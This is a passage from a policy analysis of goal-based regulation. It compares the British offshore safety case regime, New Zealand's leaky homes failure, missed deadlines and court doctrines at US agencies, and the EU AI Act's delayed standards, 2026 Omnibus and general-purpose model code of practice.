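### Safety cases on paper and in use

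No accident on the scale of Piper Alpha has happened in British waters since 1988, and operators have reported far fewer serious leaks of oil and gas than they did in the mid-1990s. The safety case regime deserves some of the credit, but it was not the only change. In 1989, before Cullen reported, the government issued a detailed rule of the old kind, ordering operators to fit emergency valves to their pipelines so that the gas in them could not feed a fire. Gas from pipelines was one of the reasons the Piper Alpha fire had been so deadly. Operators also spent heavily on safety because they had seen what had happened to Occidental's workers and its business. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson pointed out that there was very little empirical evidence on how well such regimes work.

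An operator could fail to maintain its platform even after HSE had accepted its safety case. In 2003 two men died in a leg of Shell's Brent Bravo platform when gas escaped from a corroded pipe with a temporary patch, and a court later fined Shell £900,000. Between 2004 and 2007 HSE inspected nearly a hundred installations to check the condition of their equipment. It found wide differences between operators and serious weaknesses in how some of them maintained and tested safety-critical systems. HSE could find this out because it had the staff and the authority to inspect.

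A serious failure of a safety case occurred outside the offshore regime. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. BAE Systems had written the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ had reviewed it as an independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the work had been careless because everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent analysis would have found the danger that caused the fire. He also criticised safety cases in general for becoming long, obscure documents that firms write to satisfy a requirement and then put away.

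Leveson's explanation is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. An engineer asked to find out how the system could kill someone would look for evidence of danger. A sceptical reviewer can correct for this bias. In the offshore regime that reviewer is HSE, which has no stake in keeping a platform running. The ministry that ordered the Nimrod safety case also operated the aircraft and accepted the argument.

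### New Zealand's leaky homes

Before the 1990s, New Zealand controlled building through detailed local requirements on materials and methods. According to an NZ Herald article, a government commission argued in 1990 that removing non-essential controls would encourage builders to use more of their own expertise. Parliament passed the Building Act in 1991, and a new code expressed as performance goals took effect on 1 January 1993. The code was meant to help the economy by making it easier for builders to innovate and cut costs, according to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*.

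The code required roofs and outside walls to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage. A builder could meet this goal in any way that the council or a certifier had reasonable grounds to accept. The Building Industry Authority, the new national regulator, also published "acceptable solutions", and officials had to accept a design that followed one of them. But according to the trade magazine Building Today, the solution for outside walls barely covered three types of cladding and gave no effective guidance on windows. The solution's drafters had assumed that architects would work out anything more complicated.

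Builders soon took up a fashionable style with smooth plastered walls, flat roofs and little or no overhang to keep off the rain. Many fixed the cladding straight to the frame without a gap for water to drain away. In the same decade, the industry began using untreated timber frames, which rot quickly when wet. Each of these choices could be acceptable on its own, but together they let water get in, stay in and destroy the frame behind a wall that still looked sound.

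Builders could also choose who checked their work, because the Act let private certifiers compete with the councils to approve plans and inspect sites. A certifier who raised problems could lose the next contract. Neither kind of inspector visited often enough to see every joint before the cladding covered it. Later buyers, who had chosen neither the design nor the certifier, paid for the mistakes. Some American proposals on AI would give a similar role to licensed private verifiers.

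The official inquiry, led by Don Hunn, a former senior civil servant, reported in 2002 that the whole system had failed, from design and materials to supervision and inspection, and that no single product or trade was to blame. Peter May, an American political scientist, argued more generally in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003) that the reform had given builders flexibility without matching accountability. Prescriptive rules had at least given inspectors definite requirements to enforce. The new code replaced them with loosely worded results, and no one was clearly responsible for checking that a house achieved them.

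PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated the cost at NZ$11.3 billion. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites this figure and says most people see the episode as "an extremely expensive regulatory failure". The economist Brian Easton, in *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience*, gives a range from NZ$11.3 billion, about 6 per cent of the country's annual output, to NZ$33 billion, which assumes that 110,000 homes each cost an average of NZ$300,000 to repair or replace. The British trade magazine *Building* reported that 89,000 leaky homes, a quarter of all new homes, were built between 1992 and 2002. That was the top of PricewaterhouseCoopers' range, and the firm's central estimate was about 42,000. None of these estimates includes the health costs of living in damp and mouldy rooms.

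Many owners could not recover their losses from those responsible. Some developers had set up a company for a single project and wound it up afterwards. Insurers stopped covering private certifiers for leaks, and the certifiers soon went out of business. Owners sued the councils instead, because councils could not go out of business, and ratepayers bore much of the cost. Parliament replaced the regime in 2004. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, a thesis on the failure, describes the new regime as still performance-based but more conservative. The new regime ended private certification, introduced licences for builders and designers, and led to much fuller guidance on cladding.

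The original code required houses to keep out damaging water but gave builders, inspectors and buyers no agreed way to tell whether a wall would leak before it did. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* had warned about this weakness in general terms. Building Today defends the code by arguing that not one leaky building complied with it. This is nearly true by definition, since a house that lets in damaging water has failed the requirement, so it does little to defend the code.

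### Why one worked better than the other

Britain and New Zealand each set firms a broad safety goal, left the method to them and made them responsible for the result. The two countries differed mostly in the arrangements around that goal.

HSE had specialists who could read an operator's analysis of an explosion and tell whether the assumptions were reasonable. New Zealand expected hundreds of council officers and private certifiers to judge unfamiliar claddings, including some that other countries had approved for drier climates. They had never needed that skill under prescriptive rules. Assessing each new cladding once, nationally, would have cost less than having every inspector guess, but the Authority published too little to make that possible.

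Offshore platforms were also easier to inspect than houses. A platform stays in place for decades, its operator keeps records of every leak, and inspectors can return after they have accepted the safety case. A house is open to inspection for only a few weeks, and once the cladding is on, inspectors would have to remove it to check the flashing.

The North Sea had a few dozen operators, and each needed the regulator's consent for years to come. An operator that misled HSE over one platform could expect trouble over the next. A New Zealand developer could choose who inspected its houses, sell them, close its company and start another under a new name. The number of firms cannot fully explain the difference, though, because the 1974 Act also binds hundreds of thousands of small employers whom inspectors hardly ever meet. Those employers face a reversed burden of proof and criminal penalties,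 and when a worker is injured, it is usually clear at once who was responsible.

Information about failures travelled much more slowly in New Zealand than in Britain. A gas leak is obvious within minutes and operators must report it, so HSE can see a trend before anyone dies. A rotting frame may take years to show through the plaster. The paper *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* criticises the regime for leaving implementation to local authorities with weak feedback between them and central government, so councils learned little from one another's experience. It also distinguishes risk, which insurers can price from past losses, from uncertainty, where they have no useful record of losses. Policymakers had relied on insurance and lawsuits to discipline builders, but neither could work until houses had failed. Peter Mumford, who has studied the episode in detail, suggests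 that governments should treat a new regulatory regime as an experiment and look for early signs that it is going wrong.

Britain's record with buildings supports the view that these conditions matter more than the country or the wording. Since the 1980s its building regulations have also relied on broad goals, including one that outside walls should adequately resist the spread of fire. In 2017 a fire spread up the combustible cladding of Grenfell Tower in London and killed 72 people. The public inquiry found that the official guidance was poor, that manufacturers had misled the market and that the government had ignored years of warnings, including earlier cladding fires. In 2022 Parliament responded by requiring those responsible for tall residential blocks to prepare safety case reports and submit them to a new regulator within HSE.

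## Missed deadlines and the courts in the United States

Unlike Britain's 1974 Act, most American goal-based statutes bind firms only after an agency has issued rules, so the harm a statute targets can continue while the agency writes them. The EPA was often years late in issuing rules under the Clean Air Act, and records from other federal agencies suggest that such delays are normal. The records also show that Congress can get rules sooner by requiring them instead of merely allowing them.

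### An order or a permission

The Department of the Interior manages federal land, regulates mining and protects endangered species. Between 1950 and 1987 Congress passed 348 laws that gave the department new power to make rules. Congress required a rule in 69 of them, using "shall" or "must", and left the choice to the department in the other 279, often using "may". Political scientists matched each law to the first draft rule the department based on it, using drafts published up to 1990.

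About half of the orders led to a draft rule within a year, compared with fewer than a fifth of the permissions. After four years the shares were about 60 and 25 per cent, and many of the permissions may never have produced a rule. The gap remained after adjusting for other influences, including the length of the law, any deadline in it and the department's backlog.

When Congress had ordered a rule, congressional interest sped up the department. The chance of a draft within a year rose by about 30 percentage points when lawmakers held more hearings before and after passing the law and other signs of their interest were also strong. When Congress had allowed a rule but not required one, the timing depended more on the department's staff, its experience of writing rules and its other work. Whether one party controlled both Congress and the presidency made no detectable difference.

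Congress may have ordered the rules it wanted most, or those that were easiest to write, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. The figures also cover only one department several decades ago, and they stop at the first draft. They measure whether Congress required a rule, not how clearly it described one. A law that ordered an agency to issue "rules to make AI safe" would count as an order despite its vague goal.

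### How often agencies are late

According to *Agency Delay*, a 2018 report by the Congressional Research Service, *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008), by the legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell, found that about 8 per cent of rulemakings had a statutory deadline. The average rulemaking took 511 days. Agencies with a deadline finished about 100 days sooner, but they met it in only 27 per cent of cases. A 180-day deadline, like those in the federal AI bill discussed in a later section, allows about a third of the average time.

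Campaigners on both sides of the debate over regulation have made their own counts. Public Citizen, which wants stronger regulation, looked at rules with deadlines in 2011. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, counted more than 1,400 missed deadlines between 1995 and 2014. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes much environmental regulation, studied the Clean Air Act's deadlines for factories and other fixed sources. Its report, *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty*, gives an average delay of 4.3 years.

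A 1985 report by the Environmental and Energy Study Institute and the Environmental Law Institute found that about 14 per cent of deadlines in federal environmental laws were met. The EPA was responsible for 86 per cent of those deadlines, and states and regulated firms for the rest. People most often quote the 14 per cent figure as the EPA's own record, but it only approximates that record.

| Who counted | Deadlines covered | Met on time |
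|---|---|---|
| The two environmental institutes | Federal environmental laws, up to 1985 | 14% |
| Gersen and O'Connell | Federal rulemakings, 1988 to 2003 | 27% |
| GAO (2005) | 338 actions required under the Clean Air Act | 24% |
| Public Citizen (2012) | Actions on 159 federal regulations due in 2011 | 22% |
| R Street Institute | Federal deadlines, 1995 to 2014 | Under 50% |
| Competitive Enterprise Institute | Over 1,000 Clean Air Act deadlines for fixed sources | 16% |

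The counts overlap and use different methods, so they do not show whether agencies have become more punctual. But in every count, agencies missed more than half their deadlines. Bertelli and Doherty (2019) add in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* that agencies sometimes never issue the rule, though many late rules still appear before the next major election. A deadline is best understood as a way to speed an agency up by a few months, since it rarely ensures that the rule arrives on time.

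### What a deadline changes

A deadline changes which jobs an agency does first without giving it more staff. By 1989 Congress and the courts had given the EPA about 800 deadlines. The 1985 report found that about 60 per cent of environmental deadlines allowed a year or less, and a third allowed six months or less. The congressional committees that wrote these laws did not control the EPA's budget, and members of the committees that did were often more sceptical of the laws. Between the 1981 and 1984 budgets, the EPA's operating funds fell by 22 per cent, excluding the programme for cleaning up abandoned waste sites.

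In December 1985 the EPA's head, Lee Thomas, described the result as "deadline gridlock". He said that officials could not meet every date and had to choose which ones to attempt, according to the Los Angeles Times column *The Nation* (1985). Congress had written the deadlines to limit the agency's discretion, but there were so many that officials regained some of it by deciding which to miss.

Haste can also weaken the rule. An agency may skip notice and comment if it has "good cause", and courts have sometimes accepted a very tight deadline under a complicated statute as good cause. In other cases Congress itself waives the procedure. Gersen and O'Connell concluded that faster action involves some loss of procedure and of quality in the rules. The loss could be large for AI, because developers and outside testers will often know more than the agency about the newest models, and public comments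 are one of the main ways it could learn from them.

Missed deadlines also let outsiders influence what an agency does next. The Competitive Enterprise Institute complains of "sue and settle", in which a campaign group sues over a late rule and the agency agrees to a timetable that puts the group's concerns first. Court-ordered deadlines had a similar effect on the EPA's work on toxic air pollutants. The complaint has some merit, but these groups can sue only because the agency has missed a deadline that Congress set.

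### What a court can do about delay

The Administrative Procedure Act lets people harmed by delay ask a federal court to "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The court can order the agency to decide and can set a date, but it cannot tell the agency what to decide. It can enforce only specific steps that the law requires.

The Supreme Court explained this limit in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). Conservationists wanted the Bureau of Land Management to protect wild areas in Utah from off-road vehicles, and the Bureau had a general duty to preserve that land. The justices unanimously held that a court could not enforce so broad a duty but could order an agency to issue a rule due by a fixed date. In 2017 a federal judge applied the same reasoning to the Interior Department, which had begun to review its environmental procedures for offshore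 drilling after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and then stopped. The judge would not order it to finish, because its legal duty was only to keep reviewing them.

Courts would struggle to enforce a statute that told an agency to make AI safe and required nothing more specific. Judges sometimes find a duty in loose wording, though. Congress wanted lead paint hazards removed from housing "as expeditiously as possible", and in 2009 the EPA agreed to update its standards for lead dust. When it had still proposed nothing eight years later, a federal appeals court gave it ninety days to do so. But the judges had something definite to enforce, because the EPA had already issued lead standards and accepted that they needed updating.

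When a law requires action but sets no date, most courts weigh six considerations that the D.C. Circuit listed in 1984. Judges ask how long the agency has taken, whether Congress indicated a timetable, whether people's health or only their money is at stake, what other work an order would delay, and whom the agency's delay harms. They need not find that the agency acted in bad faith. The results are hard to predict. In the 1984 case, the court excused a five-year delay over whether AT&T had overcharged telephone customers. In 1983, the same court ruled that three years was too long to wait for limits on workers' exposure to ethylene oxide, a toxic gas, and gave officials thirty days to propose them.

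Courts disagree about what to do when an agency misses a deadline that Congress set. In *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt* (1999), the Interior Department had missed a deadline to designate habitat for the Rio Grande silvery minnow, an endangered fish. The department blamed a backlog from thirteen months when Congress had barred it from spending money on such work. The Tenth Circuit held that the reason did not matter, because the Administrative Procedure Act provides that courts "shall" compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld. The Fourth and Ninth Circuits take the same view, according to Sylvester's 2024 law review article *Compelling Compliance*.

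The D.C. Circuit treats a missed deadline as one consideration among several in deciding whether to order an agency to act, and the Eighth Circuit has followed it. In a 1991 case, the FDA admitted that it had repeatedly missed a 180-day limit for deciding on generic drug applications. A manufacturer, Barr Laboratories, asked for an order. The D.C. Circuit refused because the FDA was late with everyone's applications, and an order would have moved Barr to the front of the queue and everyone else back a place. The D.C. Circuit's view matters more than most because Congress sends it many of the challenges to federal agencies.

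Sylvester argues for the strict approach. She says it should appeal to people who distrust agencies, because it keeps agencies under Congress's control, and to people who favour strong agencies, because the public gains nothing from a rule that is never issued. She also objects that a court that balances priorities is overriding the priority Congress has already set. The main argument against her, from the Barr case, is that court orders may only change the order in which an agency does its work. In 2018 a court considered a request to make the EPA issue nine overdue rules, a year after the same court had ordered more than thirty others. The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule add that an agency may have a lawful excuse if Congress gave it an impossible timetable.

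The queue argument is strong for an agency with thousands of applications or hundreds of overdue rules. It would be weaker for a new AI regulator with only a few deadlines, so the strict approach looks better there. A strict court can still allow for the agency's difficulties when it sets a new deadline. The Tenth Circuit, for example, told the Interior Department to act as soon as possible.

An agency that misses a statutory deadline does not normally lose its power to act. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that courts should not assume Congress intended that loss unless the statute clearly provides for it, because the public would suffer for the government's neglect. Firms therefore usually cannot escape regulation by waiting for a deadline to pass.

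Congress can also avoid a lawsuit by adding a fallback rule, as it did for toxic air pollutants. A 1990 law on food labelling provided that the FDA's draft rules would become final if it did not finish them within two years. The FDA, which was habitually late, largely met this deadline. But a case study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that it neglected other duties, left decisions to junior staff and arguably had too little time to settle some scientific questions. Sylvester prefers court orders to fallback rules, but a fallback rule gives the agency a reason to hurry before the deadline, while a court order comes only after it has passed.

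### Deadlines in the order on state AI laws

Outsiders generally cannot enforce the deadlines in an executive order, because these orders usually include a clause that denies them the right to sue. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order intended to stop states from regulating AI in ways his administration opposed. It gave the Justice Department thirty days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the task force could argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is otherwise unlawful.

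Three other tasks were due by 11 March 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had to explain how its ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies to AI models, including when the ban overrides state law. The Commerce Department had to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws and set conditions that would deny certain broadband funds to states with such laws. About $21 billion was at stake, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*.

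On 24 April, more than six weeks after the deadline, the agencies had not completed or publicly announced any of the three tasks, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). An FTC spokesman said the agency's statement would come out very soon. This also delayed a fourth task, because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) did not have to consider a national reporting standard for AI until ninety days after the Commerce Department identified the conflicting state laws.

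Political opposition is unlikely to explain the missed deadlines, since the agencies' leaders answered to the president who had set them. Axios suggests that the work was hard because the agencies had to quickly devise new policies that could survive in court. In March the White House did publish its recommendations for a federal AI law, but they were a four-page list of priorities, which is much easier to write.

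### Who decides what a broad statute means

A court may strike down an agency's rule even if the agency issued it on time. Judges can ask whether the agency read its statute correctly, whether Congress gave it enough guidance, and whether Congress meant to give it so much power. The Supreme Court has changed or clarified the law on all three questions since 2022, and all three matter for a statute with a goal as broad as "make AI safe".

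*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) arose from a rule requiring herring boat owners to pay for observers on board, though the statute did not clearly say who should pay. Since 1984, courts had accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice, and judges must now find the best reading themselves, though they may learn from the agency's reasoning.

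If an agency charged with making AI safe decided that "AI" includes simple spam filters, or that "safe" covers the loss of jobs, a court would now decide for itself what Congress meant. Before 2024, the agency would have had a good chance of winning if the statute was unclear. However, the Supreme Court accepted that Congress may leave such decisions to an agency, either by letting it define a term or by using a flexible word such as "reasonable". If the statute covered "frontier models, as the agency defines them by rule", judges would check that the definition stayed within the limits Congress had set and that the agency had good reasons for it. It is less clear how much freedom the word "safe" alone would give an agency.

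Agencies also keep much of their authority over facts and policy choices. In a 2025 case about the environmental review of a railway in Utah, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to such choices. A regulator's finding that a model could help someone build a weapon would therefore be much more likely to survive a court challenge than its interpretation of the term "AI".

The nondelegation doctrine, which rests on the Constitution's grant of lawmaking power to Congress, governs how much guidance Congress must give an agency. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a campaign group challenged a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services for poor and rural customers, among others. Telecommunications companies pay into the fund, and the group objected that Congress had set no limit on what the FCC could collect. The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three. It held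 that Congress had made the FCC's policy goals and the limits of its power clear enough by describing the services to be subsidised and instructing the agency to raise "sufficient" money for them.

This test is not demanding. The Court has struck down laws for giving too little guidance only twice, both in 1935. Its 2001 clean air decision upheld the EPA's duty to set standards that protect public health, though it barred the agency from considering cost. But the justices expect more guidance when a law grants more power. A statute that only told an agency to "make AI safe" would state a policy without setting any limits, because it would not specify which systems or dangers it covered or how much risk is acceptable. A court might save the statute by reading it narrowly, but a constitutional challenge would be serious. Congress could remove most of this legal risk with a few sentences naming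 the developers covered, the harms to prevent and the factors to weigh.

*Consumers' Research* also matters for private verifiers of AI. A private company helps run the FCC's Universal Service Fund and calculates how much money it needs. The Court accepted this because the company only advises the FCC, which makes the decision. The ruling would therefore give little support to a law that let a private body make binding rules for developers without an agency's approval.

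Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to exercise a power of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The EPA had tried to push the power industry from coal towards gas and renewable energy, relying on its duty to base limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". The Court held that those words were not clear enough. Earlier that year it had blocked a rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) that required employers with at least 100 workers to have them either vaccinated against covid or tested weekly. Congress had charged OSHA with making workplaces safe, but the Court thought covid was a danger of daily life and not specific to work.

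In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a 1977 emergency powers law did not allow the president to impose tariffs. Six justices agreed on the result, but only three of them relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the law was enough. The doctrine therefore remains somewhat unsettled, though an agency that takes a dramatic step based on vague statutory language is unlikely to win support from either group.

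An agency told only to make AI safe could probably require developers to report accidents, and perhaps to test their models. If it banned training models above a certain size, the industry would argue that Congress had never authorized the ban. The covid case suggests that this argument could succeed even if the ban served the statute's stated purpose. If Congress had expressly allowed the agency to block the release of models that failed its tests, the industry could still dispute the tests, the evidence or the agency's procedure, but it would have much more trouble denying that the agency had the power.

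## The EU AI Act: essential requirements, late standards and a code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets broad requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and relies on European standards bodies to spell them out. For the most powerful general-purpose models, it imposes a duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and a code of practice supplies the detail. The standards bodies received their instructions in 2023 and had finished one of the main standards by late 2026. Drafting the code took from September 2024 to July 2025.

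### Requirements that firms can meet by following a standard

The high-risk part of the Act uses a method that the Union adopted in 1985 for products such as toys and machinery. Governments had found it very slow to agree on technical details in legislation, so they limited the law to "essential requirements" and left the details to standards. A firm that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply, but only once the European Commission, the EU's executive, has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A firm may choose not to follow the standard, but it then has to show for itself that it complies.

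Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act contain the essential requirements. A provider, meaning a firm that develops a system and sells it under its own name, must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, document its work, build in logging, give its customers clear instructions and let people oversee the system effectively. The system must also achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". These duties cover systems for sensitive uses listed in an annex, including hiring, education, credit scoring and policing, and AI in products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, where a failure could injure someone.

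By Schoenbrod's test, these requirements are mostly goals. Nobody can tell from the word "appropriate" whether an employer may use software that wrongly rejects 3 per cent of good applicants. As in Britain's 1974 Act, the goals bind firms directly, so a provider has a legal duty even if nobody has written a standard.

### From Article 9 to a draft standard

Article 9 requires a provider to reduce the risks of its system until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". It does not specify who judges this or how much risk is acceptable.

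The task of filling this gap fell to JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. Its draft on risk management, prEN 18228, went out for comment in May 2026. Under the draft, the provider identifies what could go wrong in normal use and foreseeable misuse, and estimates the likelihood and severity of each harm. The provider then compares each risk with its own criteria for what is acceptable, adds controls where a risk is too high and checks the remaining risk. According to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), providers must establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability", but the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

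Suppose that two firms sell software that ranks job applicants, and that each program wrongly drops 6 in 100 qualified women and 4 in 100 qualified men. The first firm allows a gap of at most one percentage point between the two rates, so it must retrain its software before selling it. The second allows a gap of three points, so it can sell its software as it is. Both may have followed the process correctly. The draft constrains the second firm a little, because the firm has to take account of the generally accepted state of the art, and the draft includes annexes on evidence for the criteria and on fundamental rights. Discrimination law might also stop it. But the draft still leaves each firm to decide what size of gap is "acceptable".

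The draft uses existing methods for physical products and takes its definition of a risk management file from the international standard for medical devices. That standard also lets manufacturers set their own criteria, and regulators have long worked with it. But regulators have decades of experience with the harms of medical devices, and nobody has comparable records of harm from software that ranks applicants.

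### How the standards fell behind

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and wanted them by the end of April 2025. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, so firms would have had about fifteen months to prepare. The early start meant that the committee was working from a proposal that lawmakers were still changing. In 2025 the Commission issued a revised request to match the final text.

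The standards were also difficult to write. JTC 21 could not simply adopt existing international standards on AI risk, because those were mainly about risks to the organisation using AI, and the Act is about risks to other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The committee's members had to turn rights such as privacy and equal treatment into procedures that an engineer could follow and an assessor could check. They also had to reach consensus, and national standards bodies from 34 countries can comment and vote on the result. The drafts depend on one another. For example, the risk management draft relies for some of its requirements on the draft on logging and human oversight, which is late.

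By autumn 2025 the delay was serious enough for CEN and CENELEC to change their procedures. On 30 September their technical board stopped registering proposals for AI standards that the Commission had not requested, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). In October the board told JTC 21 to set up small drafting groups of experts who were already active. It also allowed the committee to skip the usual final vote on a standard if the enquiry, an earlier round of comments and voting, had gone well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the committee would then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. A valid objection might therefore not affect the first standard that firms used.

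The first main standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, a catalogue entry, lists a formal approval vote that closed in June 2026, so members apparently voted on it in the usual way. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It sets out procedures and responsibilities for a provider to comply with the Act, but an assessor cannot use it to determine how accurate a particular system should be.

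The other main standards were still drafts in late 2026.

| Subject | Standard | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Harmonised standard since 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft issued for enquiry in May 2026 |
| Data quality and bias | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 | Unpublished |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry began 28 May 2026; publication forecast for May 2027 |
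| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Unpublished |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry began 7 May 2026; publication forecast for January 2027 |

In September 2026 Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, counted 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development. The published documents included a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, but none covered accuracy or human oversight. The enquiry on logging and oversight began more than fifteen months late, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. The catalogue's forecasts can also be too pessimistic. One put the quality management standard in January 2027, about six months after it appeared.

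After a standard is published, the European Commission reviews it against the Act before citing it in the Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The quality management standard took legal effect about three months after its adoption.

### The Omnibus of 2026

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The high-risk duties would have started once standards and other support were available, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reported, with a final date in case they were never ready. Parliament and the member states' governments preferred fixed dates. The duties for sensitive uses now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026,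 six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the official reasons for the delay. The standards and the national authorities meant to supervise firms were late, which made compliance more expensive than lawmakers had expected. Applying the duties anyway would have risked different interpretations in different countries. In July 2025, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, had asked for a two-year pause.

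The comparison with Britain supports part of this argument. British employers could work under a bare duty because case law had given "reasonably practicable" a meaning and inspectors already knew the industries they visited. Almost nobody had experience applying "an appropriate level of accuracy" to hiring software, and some countries had no authority yet for providers to ask. Large companies could hire lawyers to make a defensible guess, but this would have been much harder for small ones.

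Digital rights groups opposed the delay, and they had good arguments too. People refused a job or a loan by a flawed system must wait longer for the Act's protection. Many systems will also escape the duties after they begin, because the Act exempts most systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. The Omnibus applies this exemption to a whole model or type once the provider has sold one unit. A firm that sells the first copy of a high-risk system in November 2027 may therefore keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. The delay extends the exemption to more than a year's worth of additional products.

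Article 41 of the Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself when standards are late or inadequate, and a firm that follows these has the same presumption of compliance. The preamble lists the lateness of the common specifications as another reason for delay, although the Commission was responsible for them. The Commission had also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. By June it had issued only a draft, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox.

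The Omnibus therefore had the opposite effect to the American fallback rule for toxic air pollutants, because late standards gave firms more time instead of unpredictable limits. The Commission's original proposal would have built this reward for delay into the Act, at least up to its final date. Fixed dates reward delay less, but lawmakers showed in 2026 that they were willing to move them.

The new timetable is still tight. If the standard on logging and human oversight appears in May 2027 as forecast, and the Commission takes three months to review and cite it, providers will have about three months before the duties start, compared with up to fifteen months under the original plan.

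Lawmakers moved faster when they wrote the prohibited conduct into the law. The same Omnibus bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban takes effect on 2 December 2026, about four months after the law entered into force, and does not depend on a standard. It clearly prohibits services that exist to undress people in photographs. But it is partly goal-based, because a provider whose general image generator could foreseeably produce such material must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

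### A code for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model can perform many kinds of task, and other companies build products on it. All providers must document their models and publish a summary of the content used to train them. The Act imposes further duties if a model has "systemic risk", which is presumed if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 requires the provider to test the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines for another year. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

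The duty to mitigate leaves as much open as any requirement in the high-risk chapter. The Act provides for harmonised standards here too eventually, but in the meantime it required the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to have a code of practice drafted by 2 May 2025. If no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could impose its own common rules.

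The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts, many of them academics, as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures to reduce risk. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote *From Principles to Rules*, was a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal governance. Almost a thousand people took part, from AI companies, universities, campaign groups and elsewhere, and the leading developers had separate workshops with the chairs. After the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, the chairs published drafts in November, December and March. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties began.

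The first list of signatories, published on 1 August 2025, included about two dozen companies, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the list.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties are binding. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies, and any other company must show this in another way. The AI Office seems to treat the code as the benchmark for both. In Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a lawyer who represents model providers describes the choice as signing the code "or complying with its three chapters another way". In practice, a company that does not sign is in a similar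 position to a British employer who departs from an approved code. The EU code has a weaker legal effect, though, because the preamble to the Omnibus states that a code of practice gives no presumption of compliance.

### Companies choose the level of acceptable risk

The code's safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. A signatory must write a framework explaining how it will manage such risks, and apply it throughout a model's life. The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also look for other risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights.

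For each risk, the company must define measurable tiers, mostly in terms of what a model can do, including at least one that its current models have not reached. It must explain why it considers a given tier acceptable with the safeguards it plans to use, and leave a safety margin because tests can underestimate a model's capabilities. If the risk is unacceptable under the company's own criteria, the company must reduce it before releasing the model.

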